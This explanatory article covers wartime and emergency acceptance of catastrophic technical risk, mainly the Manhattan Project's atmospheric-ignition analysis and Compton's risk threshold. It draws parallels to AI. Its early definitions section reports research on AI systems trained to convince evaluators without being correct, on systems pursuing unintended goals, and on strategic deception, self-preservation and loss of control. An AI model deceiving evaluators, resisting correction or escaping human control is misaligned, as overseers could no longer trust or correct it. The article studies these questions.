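# Acceptance of catastrophic technical risk in war and existential emergency

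## What accepting catastrophic risk in an emergency means

Governments facing defeat in war, or mass death from disease, have sometimes pressed ahead with technologies that could themselves have caused a disaster. Usually, a government's scientists offer something new that might prevent defeat, but they cannot rule out that it will go wrong and kill more people than the enemy would. In peacetime the government could refuse or wait for more tests, but in an emergency people may also die while it waits.

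The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Before testing a bomb, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A comparable choice could arise with artificial intelligence (AI) if a government that fears defeat pays for systems that their developers are not sure they can control.

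### Terms

*Catastrophic technical risk* is the chance that a technology malfunctions or behaves in an unforeseen way and, as a result, kills very many people or ends humanity. The term would cover a bomb that set fire to the air, but not the deaths caused by a bomb that destroys its target city as designed. There is no agreed number for "very many". *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on large AI developers, sets a low threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

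*Emergency sponsorship* means that a government funds, directs or legally protects a project while believing that it faces defeat or mass death, even if that belief is wrong. The race against a German bomb programme shaped American decisions, although that programme turned out to be far behind. Sponsorship can also change which rules apply. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. An AI system in federal hands might therefore be exempt from a rule that covers an identical commercial system.

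*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims other than those its developers intended. It can happen without anyone intending harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways. Developers may reward an imperfect measure of what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system may also learn the wrong aim from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

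*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their interests. A misaligned system does not always lead to loss of control, since sufficient safety measures might still contain it (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for losing control: the system can undermine human control, it tends to use that capability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A government in a hurry most directly influences the third of these, deployment, because it decides what access and permissions the system gets.

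### Four ways of accepting more risk

A historian who writes that a government "accepted more risk" could mean at least four different things. An invented example helps distinguish them. A country under invasion has designed a chemical plant to make a new aircraft fuel, and a leak could kill tens of thousands of people in a nearby city. In peacetime, the country's safety board would let the plant run only after two years of trials and if the chance of a major leak were below 1 in 100,000 a year.

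Suppose first that the engineers complete the trials and put the chance of a leak at 1 in 500 a year. The cabinet believes the figure and starts the plant anyway. It has raised its *acceptance threshold*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still go ahead.

Now suppose that the cabinet keeps the limit of 1 in 100,000 but replaces the trials with six weeks of calculation, which gives a result just under the limit. It has lowered the *standard of proof* by accepting weaker evidence of safety. The plant may be as safe as the calculation suggests, but an estimate of the risk should also include the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and such a mistake would mean a 1 in 100 chance of a leak, the overall chance of a leak is about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the cabinet's limit.

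People easily confuse weak evidence with low probability. For example, Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence from systems available up to mid-2025. They were grading the strength and direction of the evidence, not estimating probability. Much of the weakness came from artificial test conditions, and they doubt that anyone could responsibly run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties. An official who read "weakly plausible" as "unlikely" would be accepting more risk than the rating supports.

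A government can also bypass the people who could refuse, or never inform them. In the invented country, the minister registers the fuel plant as a soap works, so the safety board does not inspect it and the city council never debates it, although either could have stopped it. The engineering might be excellent, but nobody outside the project has the chance to say no.

Or the government may shift the potential harm onto others by building the plant beside a colonial town whose inhabitants have no vote, instead of beside the capital. The chance of a leak and the quality of the evidence stay the same, but the people who would die are no longer those the cabinet answers to.

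Real decisions tend to combine these kinds of acceptance. Secrecy keeps out objectors, and a project with fewer critics is likely to have weaker evidence. A measure that lessens one problem can also worsen another. Moving a dangerous plant to a desert exposes fewer people, but it may put the whole danger on a few families whom nobody asked. Each kind leaves a different trace in the archives, so finding one does not establish the others. A tolerated probability may appear as a number in a minute or memorandum, if it was recorded at all. Weaker evidence appears in a shortened test schedule, a bypassed authority in a document's distribution list, and a shifted harm on a map.

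### The Manhattan Project, 1939–1946

The American atomic programme began amid fear of a German bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in Berlin in December 1938. Refugee physicists in America, among them the Hungarian Leo Szilard, expected German scientists to see that it might lead to a bomb. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the US Department of Energy, finds that no single decision created the American programme. President Franklin Roosevelt committed the country to it in steps.

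| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1939 | Roosevelt receives a letter from Albert Einstein, drafted with Szilard's help, about "extremely powerful bombs" and German interest in them. He appoints a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs. |
| June 1940 | Vannevar Bush, a science administrator, takes charge of a new national research committee and absorbs Briggs's group into it. |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee concludes that a uranium bomb is feasible in about two years. |
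| January 1942 | Roosevelt, now at war with Japan and Germany, approves the bomb effort. |
| September 1942 | Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, takes command. |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction. |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt authorises full-scale production plants. |
| Spring 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. |
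| May 1945 | Germany surrenders. Work on the bomb continues. |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists explode a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test. |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the act creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which takes over in January 1947. |

Groves ran the project for speed. In November 1942 the committee that set its military policy decided to skip pilot plants, the small trial versions that manufacturers normally build first. This led to breakdowns. At the first electromagnetic plant for separating uranium, as Gosling recounts, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out, and Groves had to shut the first unit down in December 1943. Secrecy helped with the pace by letting the project's leaders decide with "little regard for normal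 peacetime political considerations". Many of the workers didn't know what they had been making until they heard radio reports about Hiroshima.

Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb into three phases: about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment that cost only $15 million, and three years of major commitment that cost more than a hundred times as much. He puts the total to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion, roughly nine days of American war spending. Spending on the bomb peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of American GDP. Brookings, in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, gives $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945, and Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, give $2.2 billion by the end of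 the war. The totals differ partly because they use different closing dates and include different expenses.

The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans. As the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog Restricted Data (2013), this figure leaves out everyone who had already left or had yet to arrive. Turnover was high, and Ord estimates that around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

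### Why comparison with peacetime is hard

To show that an emergency made a government accept more risk, one needs to know what it would have accepted otherwise. A few industries have written limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about 1 in 114,000 per year of continuous flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. But these limits come from mature industries and are little help in judging an accident that could kill everyone. In 1942 nobody had run a self-sustaining chain reaction before, so Groves and Fermi had no peacetime limit to relax.

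AI is closer to the nuclear physics of 1942 than to aviation in this respect. Developers mostly set capability thresholds, levels of performance at which they promise extra safeguards, rather than limits on the probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practice in other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Some commitments had also weakened between versions without a clear justification. If one of these companies accepted more risk under a government contract, an outsider would struggle to prove it, because the company had never stated how much risk it accepted before.

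The starting level of risk can also drift upward. Ziosi and colleagues describe a growing reliance on *marginal risk*, the danger a new system adds relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Each addition can look small while the total risk grows. An emergency project might then appear no riskier than ordinary practice only because ordinary practice had already become riskier.

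Wartime secrecy makes a lack of recorded objections weak evidence of consent. A worker who did not know what the plant was for could hardly object to its dangers, and an objection made in conversation may have left no written record. The Federation of American Scientists, in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), credits the Manhattan Project with pioneering or refining secret budgets, minimal notification to Congress and the practice of telling each worker only what the job required. The Department of Energy did not post the official history's volume on intelligence and security until 2014. Even the number of scientists involved is uncertain, as Ord found no proper count, only an outside estimate of 6,000 to 10,000.

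An emergency changes the tolerance for danger, but it also brings money, priority for scarce materials and a country's best scientists, and some of these resources can go into safety. Fehner and Gosling report that fear of a major accident, along with secrecy, led the project to put its production plants at remote sites. A peacetime programme with a tenth of the budget might have tested more slowly and still had worse protection, so a short schedule alone does not show that the wartime programme was less safe.

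The hardest problem in judging these risks may be that a good outcome can be luck. A good outcome is only about 1.1 times as likely for a project with a 1 in a million chance of disaster as for one with a 1 in 10 chance, so it is little help in telling them apart. The Trinity test ended without a disaster, but heavy fallout reached several ranch families whom the Army's survey had missed. Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, told Groves afterwards that the site was too small for another test of that size except under very special conditions. And if a project that risked all of humanity had ended in disaster, nobody would be left to record it. Calculations, minutes and test plans from before the event are therefore better evidence of the risk a government accepted than a good outcome is.

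## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's physicists asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere through nuclear fusion rather than ordinary fire. The heat of a fission bomb can make light atomic nuclei fuse, or join together, which can release more energy. If fusing nuclei in the air heated their neighbours enough to make them fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

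### From Berkeley to Trinity

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley, California, to work out how a bomb would behave. Among them were Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, the official history of Los Alamos, dates the meeting to late June, while Chadwick, Hale and colleagues (2023), in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, place it in July. Much of the discussion was about what later became the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi had suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Teller now asked whether such an explosion could also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

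Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for the physics of the bomb, travelling by train to the Michigan lake where Compton was on holiday. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943 and gives Los Alamos as the starting point. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) gives the summer of 1942 and Berkeley, which fits Bethe's memory that the trip directly followed the Berkeley discussions. By Compton's later account, he and Oppenheimer concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite.

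Bethe, meanwhile, worked on the problem himself. In a 1991 interview, transcribed in the science journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He thought that Teller had accepted this very quickly, and that Oppenheimer had accepted it on returning from Michigan. According to Nautilus, Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Ord calls these assumptions very conservative, meaning that they erred towards overestimating the danger. Work on the bomb continued, and at Los Alamos Teller had Konopinski study the question in more detail.

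German physicists faced a similar question about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control and getting no final answer. The possibility of an uncontrolled reaction did not please Hitler, but Nautilus attributes Germany's decision not to seriously pursue a bomb to doubts that it would be ready in time to affect the war.

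On 16 July 1945, shortly before the Trinity test, Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe it would and wanted to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the initiator, the part that supplies the first neutrons, would fail. James Conant, a chemist who helped to oversee the project, had expected a short flash. When the light lasted for seconds, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. By his account, people had been joking about it a few minutes earlier, so people at the test site were still talking about the idea, although there is little sign that anyone there expected it to happen.

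### What the physicists had written before the test

The best-known analysis of the danger is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They wrote it in 1946, the year after the Trinity test, too late to inform the decision to test. The report is usually dated 14 August, though another listing gives April, which is still nine months after Trinity. Popular accounts sometimes treat it as the document that cleared the test. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, puts it six months before Trinity.

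Hawkins describes an earlier calculation in a review of what the physicists knew when Los Alamos held its opening conferences in April 1943. They had assumed the highest reaction rates that theory allowed, and still found that heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Hawkins wrote this summary after the war, in 1946 and 1947. Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written a 1943 report, numbered LA-001, but it appears in the literature mainly as a reference. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski and a colleague, which would fit LA-001 and LA-602.

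The Los Alamos physicists very probably had a written numerical argument two years before Trinity. The detailed version now available to check came later and may not follow the same reasoning at every step.

The date LA-602 became public is less clear. Nautilus gives 1973, and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979. The released copy is stamped "verified unclassified", which suggests that officials reviewed its status again after first declassifying it. That might explain the two dates. Either way, outsiders could not examine the full argument for at least 27 years. They could read its conclusion much sooner, because Bethe discussed the question in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946 and Los Alamos distributed Hawkins's history in December 1961.

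### How the reaction would spread

Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other. They fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome this repulsion, or if they tunnel through it, a quantum effect that becomes very rare at low speeds. Heating air makes its nuclei move faster. For fusion to spread through air, each newly heated region must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it to its surroundings.

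Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen-14, the common form of nitrogen, because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can fuse and then break up into magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), whereas a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per atom. Physicists also express temperature in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

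How much energy fusion supplies depends on how often nuclei meet and how often a meeting leads to fusion. The usual measure is the *cross-section*, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei, so the report adopted a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever the physics was in doubt. It set the cross-section at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), about the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every collision led to fusion. It also credited every fusion with the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. The gain per nitrogen nucleus is then

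gain = ½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × 17.7 MeV,

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross-section and *v* is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. With *σ* at 2 barns, the formula gives 0.42 × √*T* MeV per microsecond, where *T* is the temperature in MeV, or about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at 10 MeV. The physicists also tried a second version, in which the cross-section fell away at energies too low to overcome the repulsion. This makes the gain far smaller in cooler air.

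They also considered other fuel. An explosion over the sea could add hydrogen to the air as steam, and the fragments from one fusion might react with more nitrogen. The cross-section for hydrogen and nitrogen could hardly exceed about 1 barn, and experiments with neutrons and alpha particles had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. Neither process could add much to the gain already assumed for nitrogen.

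The heated air loses energy mainly through X-rays. At these temperatures electrons are separated from their atoms, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus slows down and emits an X-ray. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy leaves the heated region. How fast it leaves depends on how hot the electrons are. Electrons are thousands of times lighter than nitrogen nuclei and pick up energy from them slowly, so they stay much cooler than the nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei.

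### The safety factor

The safety factor in LA-602 is the rate at which heated air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion supplies it. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. It is large in relatively cool air and falls as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, each nitrogen nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose about 2.1 MeV.

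This is a thin margin for such a danger, and engineers often allow a larger one in a bridge. If the physicists had underestimated the gain or overestimated the loss by 60%, the margin would have disappeared. But they had already deliberately exaggerated the gain in several ways.

The earlier calculation had found a much larger safety margin. Hawkins reports that at 3 MeV the reaction failed to sustain itself by a factor of 60. The lower temperature does not explain the difference. The formula above gives a gain of about 0.73 MeV per microsecond at 3 MeV, so a factor of 60 would require a loss of about 44 MeV per microsecond, some twenty times the loss that LA-602 implies at 10 MeV. Losses would be about that large if the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, since the standard formula for X-ray emission then gives roughly 40 MeV per microsecond. The wartime physicists had therefore probably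 assumed that electrons and nuclei had the same temperature, and the margin shrank when the later report allowed for cooler electrons. If so, their safety factor before Trinity was too high, although it applied to temperatures that their bomb could not come near.

The safety margin would be greater in a very large fireball, according to LA-602. X-rays escape from a small ball of hot air, but in a larger one they collide with hot electrons on the way out and, on average, take energy from them, which cools the air further. LA-602 estimates that this would stop a spreading reaction after a distance on the order of a hundred metres, which is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

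### How much air the bomb would have to heat

A high temperature at one point isn't enough to start a spreading reaction. The alpha particles from fusion carry much of the energy, and in air this hot they would travel about 57 metres before losing it. In a much smaller ball of hot air, they would escape into the surrounding cold air and the reaction would die out. LA-602 therefore considers what it would take to heat a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV.

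| Step | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Volume of a sphere 57 metres in radius | 776,000 cubic metres |
| Atomic nuclei in that much air | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Average energy of a nucleus at 10 MeV (1.5 × *T*) | 15 MeV |
| Energy needed to heat the nuclei | 6 × 10³² MeV, or 10²⁰ joules |
| Energy released by Trinity, at 21 kilotons | 8.8 × 10¹³ joules |
| Energy needed divided by energy released | 1.1 million |

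The electrons would also need some energy, but not enough to change the order of magnitude. To supply the total, a bomb would have to completely fission more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, while the Trinity bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram.

Some accounts say that Trinity fell short of igniting the atmosphere by eight orders of magnitude. Its total energy was too small by a factor of about 1.1 million, or six orders of magnitude. LA-602 estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in the necessary way, because most of it leaves the bomb as radiation. With that limit, the factor is about 110 million, so the accounts are right if one accepts the 1% estimate.

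Uncertainty about Trinity's yield hardly affects this. The established figure is 21 kilotons. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) derives 24.8 ± 2 kilotons from trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) find only 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, which they think roughly matches the plutonium core's share of the yield. The ratio in the table would be about 0.9 million with the higher estimate and 2.5 million with the lower.

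The choice of reaction matters more. Two nitrogen nuclei can also turn into oxygen and carbon. These fragments carry more charge than an alpha particle and would stop within about 7 metres, so the bomb would have to heat only about 1/540 as much air. That cuts the shortfall from a factor of about 100 million to about 200,000. But this reaction also releases less energy, which raises the safety factor.

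The bomb was also far too cool to ignite the atmosphere. According to Hawkins, 3 MeV was more than 100 times the temperature physicists had calculated for a fission bomb, which puts the bomb below about 350 million degrees. At that temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse only by tunnelling, and a rough estimate makes fusion about 10^40 times rarer than it would be if every collision led to fusion, as had been assumed.

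### What the 1946 report left open

LA-602 is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that an unlimited spread is even less likely. But its argument that the reaction would die out assumed a simple, flat wave of burning moving through the air. The three physicists thought it remotely possible that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself.

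They also pointed out that even if a reaction stopped after a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination might still be catastrophic worldwide. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They were partly looking ahead to larger weapons. The report treats the hydrogen bomb as possibly more dangerous than a fission bomb, because burning deuterium puts less of its energy into radiation and might leave more to heat the air. Teller had been more reassuring in October 1945, writing to Fermi that the hydrogen bomb would not concentrate energy any more than the atomic bomb did and that there was not the remotest possibility of igniting the atmosphere. Teller added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists' conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known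 facts". This admission came from the person who first raised the danger, but Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a reason to make it look safer than the bomb tested at Trinity.

### The measurements at Oak Ridge

Wiescher and Langanke report that in the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator for the missing experiments. Physicists used it to fire medium-weight nuclei at each other and measure how often they fused. They tested nitrogen with nitrogen, and also oxygen with oxygen because American weapons scientists had begun to wonder about explosions in the sea. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who did the work and later a director of the laboratory, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data.

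Later measurements found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. By the 1970s they pointed to a cross-section of no more than about 1 barn, half the assumed value. Because the energy gain is proportional to the cross-section, this would raise the minimum safety factor from 1.6 to at least 3.2. At the energies nuclei actually reach in a fireball, a few hundred thousand electronvolts at most, the cross-section is far lower still.

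This mattered more for hydrogen bombs than for Trinity. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ joules. That is about 1/460 of the energy needed to heat the 57-metre sphere, but roughly enough to heat the 7-metre one if all of it went into the sphere. A shortage of energy was therefore no longer enough to rule out ignition by weapons of this size, and the case for their safety depended on the temperature they could reach and the balance of energy gain and loss. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, published a more general analysis and concluded that no explosion could make a nuclear reaction spread through the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. They found that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

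### Whether Trinity was reckless

Bethe never accepted that the physicists had risked igniting the atmosphere. When a story spread that Compton had set a limit of three in a million on the chance of ignition, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* agrees that the physicists already knew this by the time of Fermi's joke. Hawkins thought "science and common sense" had ruled it out, since the electrical repulsion between nuclei was among the best understood phenomena in physics.

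Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously and putting some of their best people on it, but doubts that they checked the calculation well enough. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work, so they had reason to welcome a reassuring answer. Ord argues that with so much at stake, the chance of a major error in the calculation should have been below 1%, and nobody had shown that it was. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when the same laboratory overlooked a reaction in the fuel and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

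Los Alamos physicists had already misjudged fusion during the war, which showed that they could not be certain about a cross-section no one had measured. At Berkeley they thought a hydrogen bomb would be fairly easy to ignite, but it took another ten years. Chadwick and colleagues describe the surprise when experiments found that deuterium fuses with tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen, about a hundred times as readily as it does with itself. When physicists at Purdue University sent in early results in 1943, Bethe for a time "simply did not believe" them.

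Even so, that kind of surprise could not easily have made Trinity dangerous. The physicists had already assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei led to fusion, so they were unlikely to have underestimated the reaction rate. An error in the safety factor would not have been enough either, because the bomb could not heat the air to the temperatures at which that factor became small. Their conclusion about Trinity could have been wrong only if they had misjudged the repulsion between nuclei or the heat of the bomb by an enormous margin, or had missed an entirely different process. Castle Bravo shows that good physicists can miss a process, but a factor of three in the yield is very small compared with a shortfall of 200,000, let alone 100 million.

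Bethe has the better case on the physics. The probability of ignition in July 1945 was almost certainly far too small to make Trinity a reckless gamble with the atmosphere. But the physicists may still have checked less than they should have. Wiescher and Langanke judge that without measured cross-sections the physicists could not call ignition impossible, and the experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had thought necessary in 1942 did not take place until years after the test. Compton, who had authority over the work, never saw Bethe's calculations, according to Bethe. The people who checked the danger were all members of the project, and two of them, Teller and Konopinski, had been present when it first came up.

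Outside criticism came once the bomb was public. In March 1946, before the Navy's planned underwater test in the Pacific, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe, worried that an explosion might ignite the water. Bridgman, who would win a Nobel Prize later that year for work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. The head of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, passed the letter on to Groves. Bridgman was wrong about the water, but his letter meant that the physicists had to answer someone who did not already agree with them.

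Ord suggests two ways the project could have had such a critic during the war without giving up secrecy. One group of scientists could have made the best possible case against the test, and another could have worked through the problem separately to see whether it reached the same answer. This would have occupied a few physicists, out of the thousands of scientists on the project, for some weeks or months. It would not have required new theory either. George Gamow and Teller had used the same method to calculate fusion rates in stars in 1938, and the reasoning in LA-602 does not depend on anything that happened at Trinity. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could probably have written much the same report before July 1945, and found the thinner margin while there was still time for someone else to check it.

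## How small a chance of extinction wartime leaders would accept

The Trinity test almost certainly could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Oppenheimer and Compton did not know that when they first discussed the danger in 1942. The best evidence of how large a risk of this they might have accepted is two statements by Compton, both published long after the war, which do not quite agree.

Two accounts differ on how much risk Compton would accept. In one, which Nautilus quotes, he said that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, this means he would accept no risk at all. The other is an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, Compton had decided to stop work on the atomic bomb if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater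 than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Hans Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. In April 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the figure, and the physicist Kurt Gottfried relayed a different explanation from him. Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large" (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

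Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the three in a million figure, since LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. But he thinks Compton probably did state it, because Compton had strong reason to correct a story that made him seem willing to gamble with humanity's future and, as far as Kent knows, never did. Kent infers that Compton really believed the Allied bomb effort could justify roughly that chance of global catastrophe, but no more.

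This is reasonable, but Compton's silence is weak evidence. He died in 1962, three years after the interview, and he may not have thought a Sunday supplement worth answering. Even if Buck quoted him correctly, he was describing a wartime decision about seventeen years after it was made. The figure is better evidence of the risk Compton was willing to defend in public in 1959 than of a rule he applied in 1942.

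### What three in a million amounts to

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so Compton's limit of three in a million corresponds to about 6,900 *expected deaths*. This is an average, since either nobody or everybody would have died. The war killed at least 60 million people in six years, or about 6,900 every six hours.

Kent defends measuring risk by expected deaths in a later dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that smashes atomic nuclei together. In 1999 physicists considered whether it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. One group calculated that the chance over ten years was below 2 in 100 million and called this safe. Kent multiplied that figure by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths.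 He argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The physicist who led the group called the multiplication "absurd". But societies usually treat one accident that kills a thousand people as at least as bad as a thousand separate deaths. If they are right, a small chance of extinction is at least as bad as its expected deaths suggest.

Kent then compares this with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of disposal sites to keep improving safety until the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people fell below 1 in a million a year. Such accidents would typically kill a handful of people, and Kent assumes five. A 1 in a million chance of killing five people each year is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the world's population of 6 billion gives slightly less than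 10⁻¹⁵, so a consistent policy would allow at most about a 1 in a million billion chance a year of killing everyone. Compton's limit for the bomb was 3 billion times as high.

Counting future people would make the limit stricter still. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time, each for a hundred years, and humanity lasts the billion years the planet has left, then 10¹⁷ people are still to come. Including them brings Kent's limit to 10⁻²² a year. He admits that including them is controversial, because it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born.

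An obvious objection to the comparison is that the bomb, unlike a waste site, might have protected people from Hitler. Kent grants that a cost-benefit analysis could justify a higher risk than his limits allow, though it could not make the risk negligible. Judging Compton's limit therefore requires taking into account what the bomb might have prevented.

### The break-even risk

The *break-even risk* is the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back have the same expected harm. Suppose that a country's chance of defeat is *p*₀ if it holds back and *p*₁ if it builds the new technology. Let *d* be the harm of defeat as a fraction of the harm of extinction, and *r* the chance that the technology causes extinction. The expected harm of holding back is *p*₀ × *d*, and the expected harm of going ahead is about *r* + *p*₁ × *d*. These are equal when

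*r* = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *d*.

The break-even risk is the fall in the probability of defeat multiplied by the badness of defeat as a fraction of the badness of extinction. The table gives three cases in which the technology lowers the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points. The third column expresses the badness of defeat as an equivalent number of deaths, counting only people alive in 1942.

| Case | Defeat as a fraction of extinction | Equivalent deaths | Break-even risk |
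|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat costs tens of millions of lives | 1% | 23 million | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Compton's limit, worked backwards | 0.003% | 69,000 | 0.0003% (3 in a million) |
| Defeat is as bad as extinction | 100% | 2.3 billion | 10% |

Compton's limit looks very strict in this light. It would make sense only if a Nazi victory were no worse than 69,000 deaths, and by the end of 1942 the Nazis had already murdered millions. Perhaps he expected the bomb to make much less difference to the outcome. If defeat were 1% as bad as extinction, his limit would fit a bomb that cut the chance of defeat by only 0.03 percentage points.

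Compton may instead have given some weight to future generations, though much less than Kent does. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives and defeat the loss of 23 million, the break-even risk in the first case drops to about 1 in 40 billion, and Compton's limit is some 130,000 times too high. Most likely, he never did a calculation like this and chose a number that sounded very small.

The formula is least accurate for large risks, because some of the catastrophes would strike a country that was going to lose anyway. For example, if the technology cuts the chance of defeat from 50% to 40% and defeat is as bad as extinction, the formula gives a break-even risk of 10%, but the exact figure is nearly 17%.

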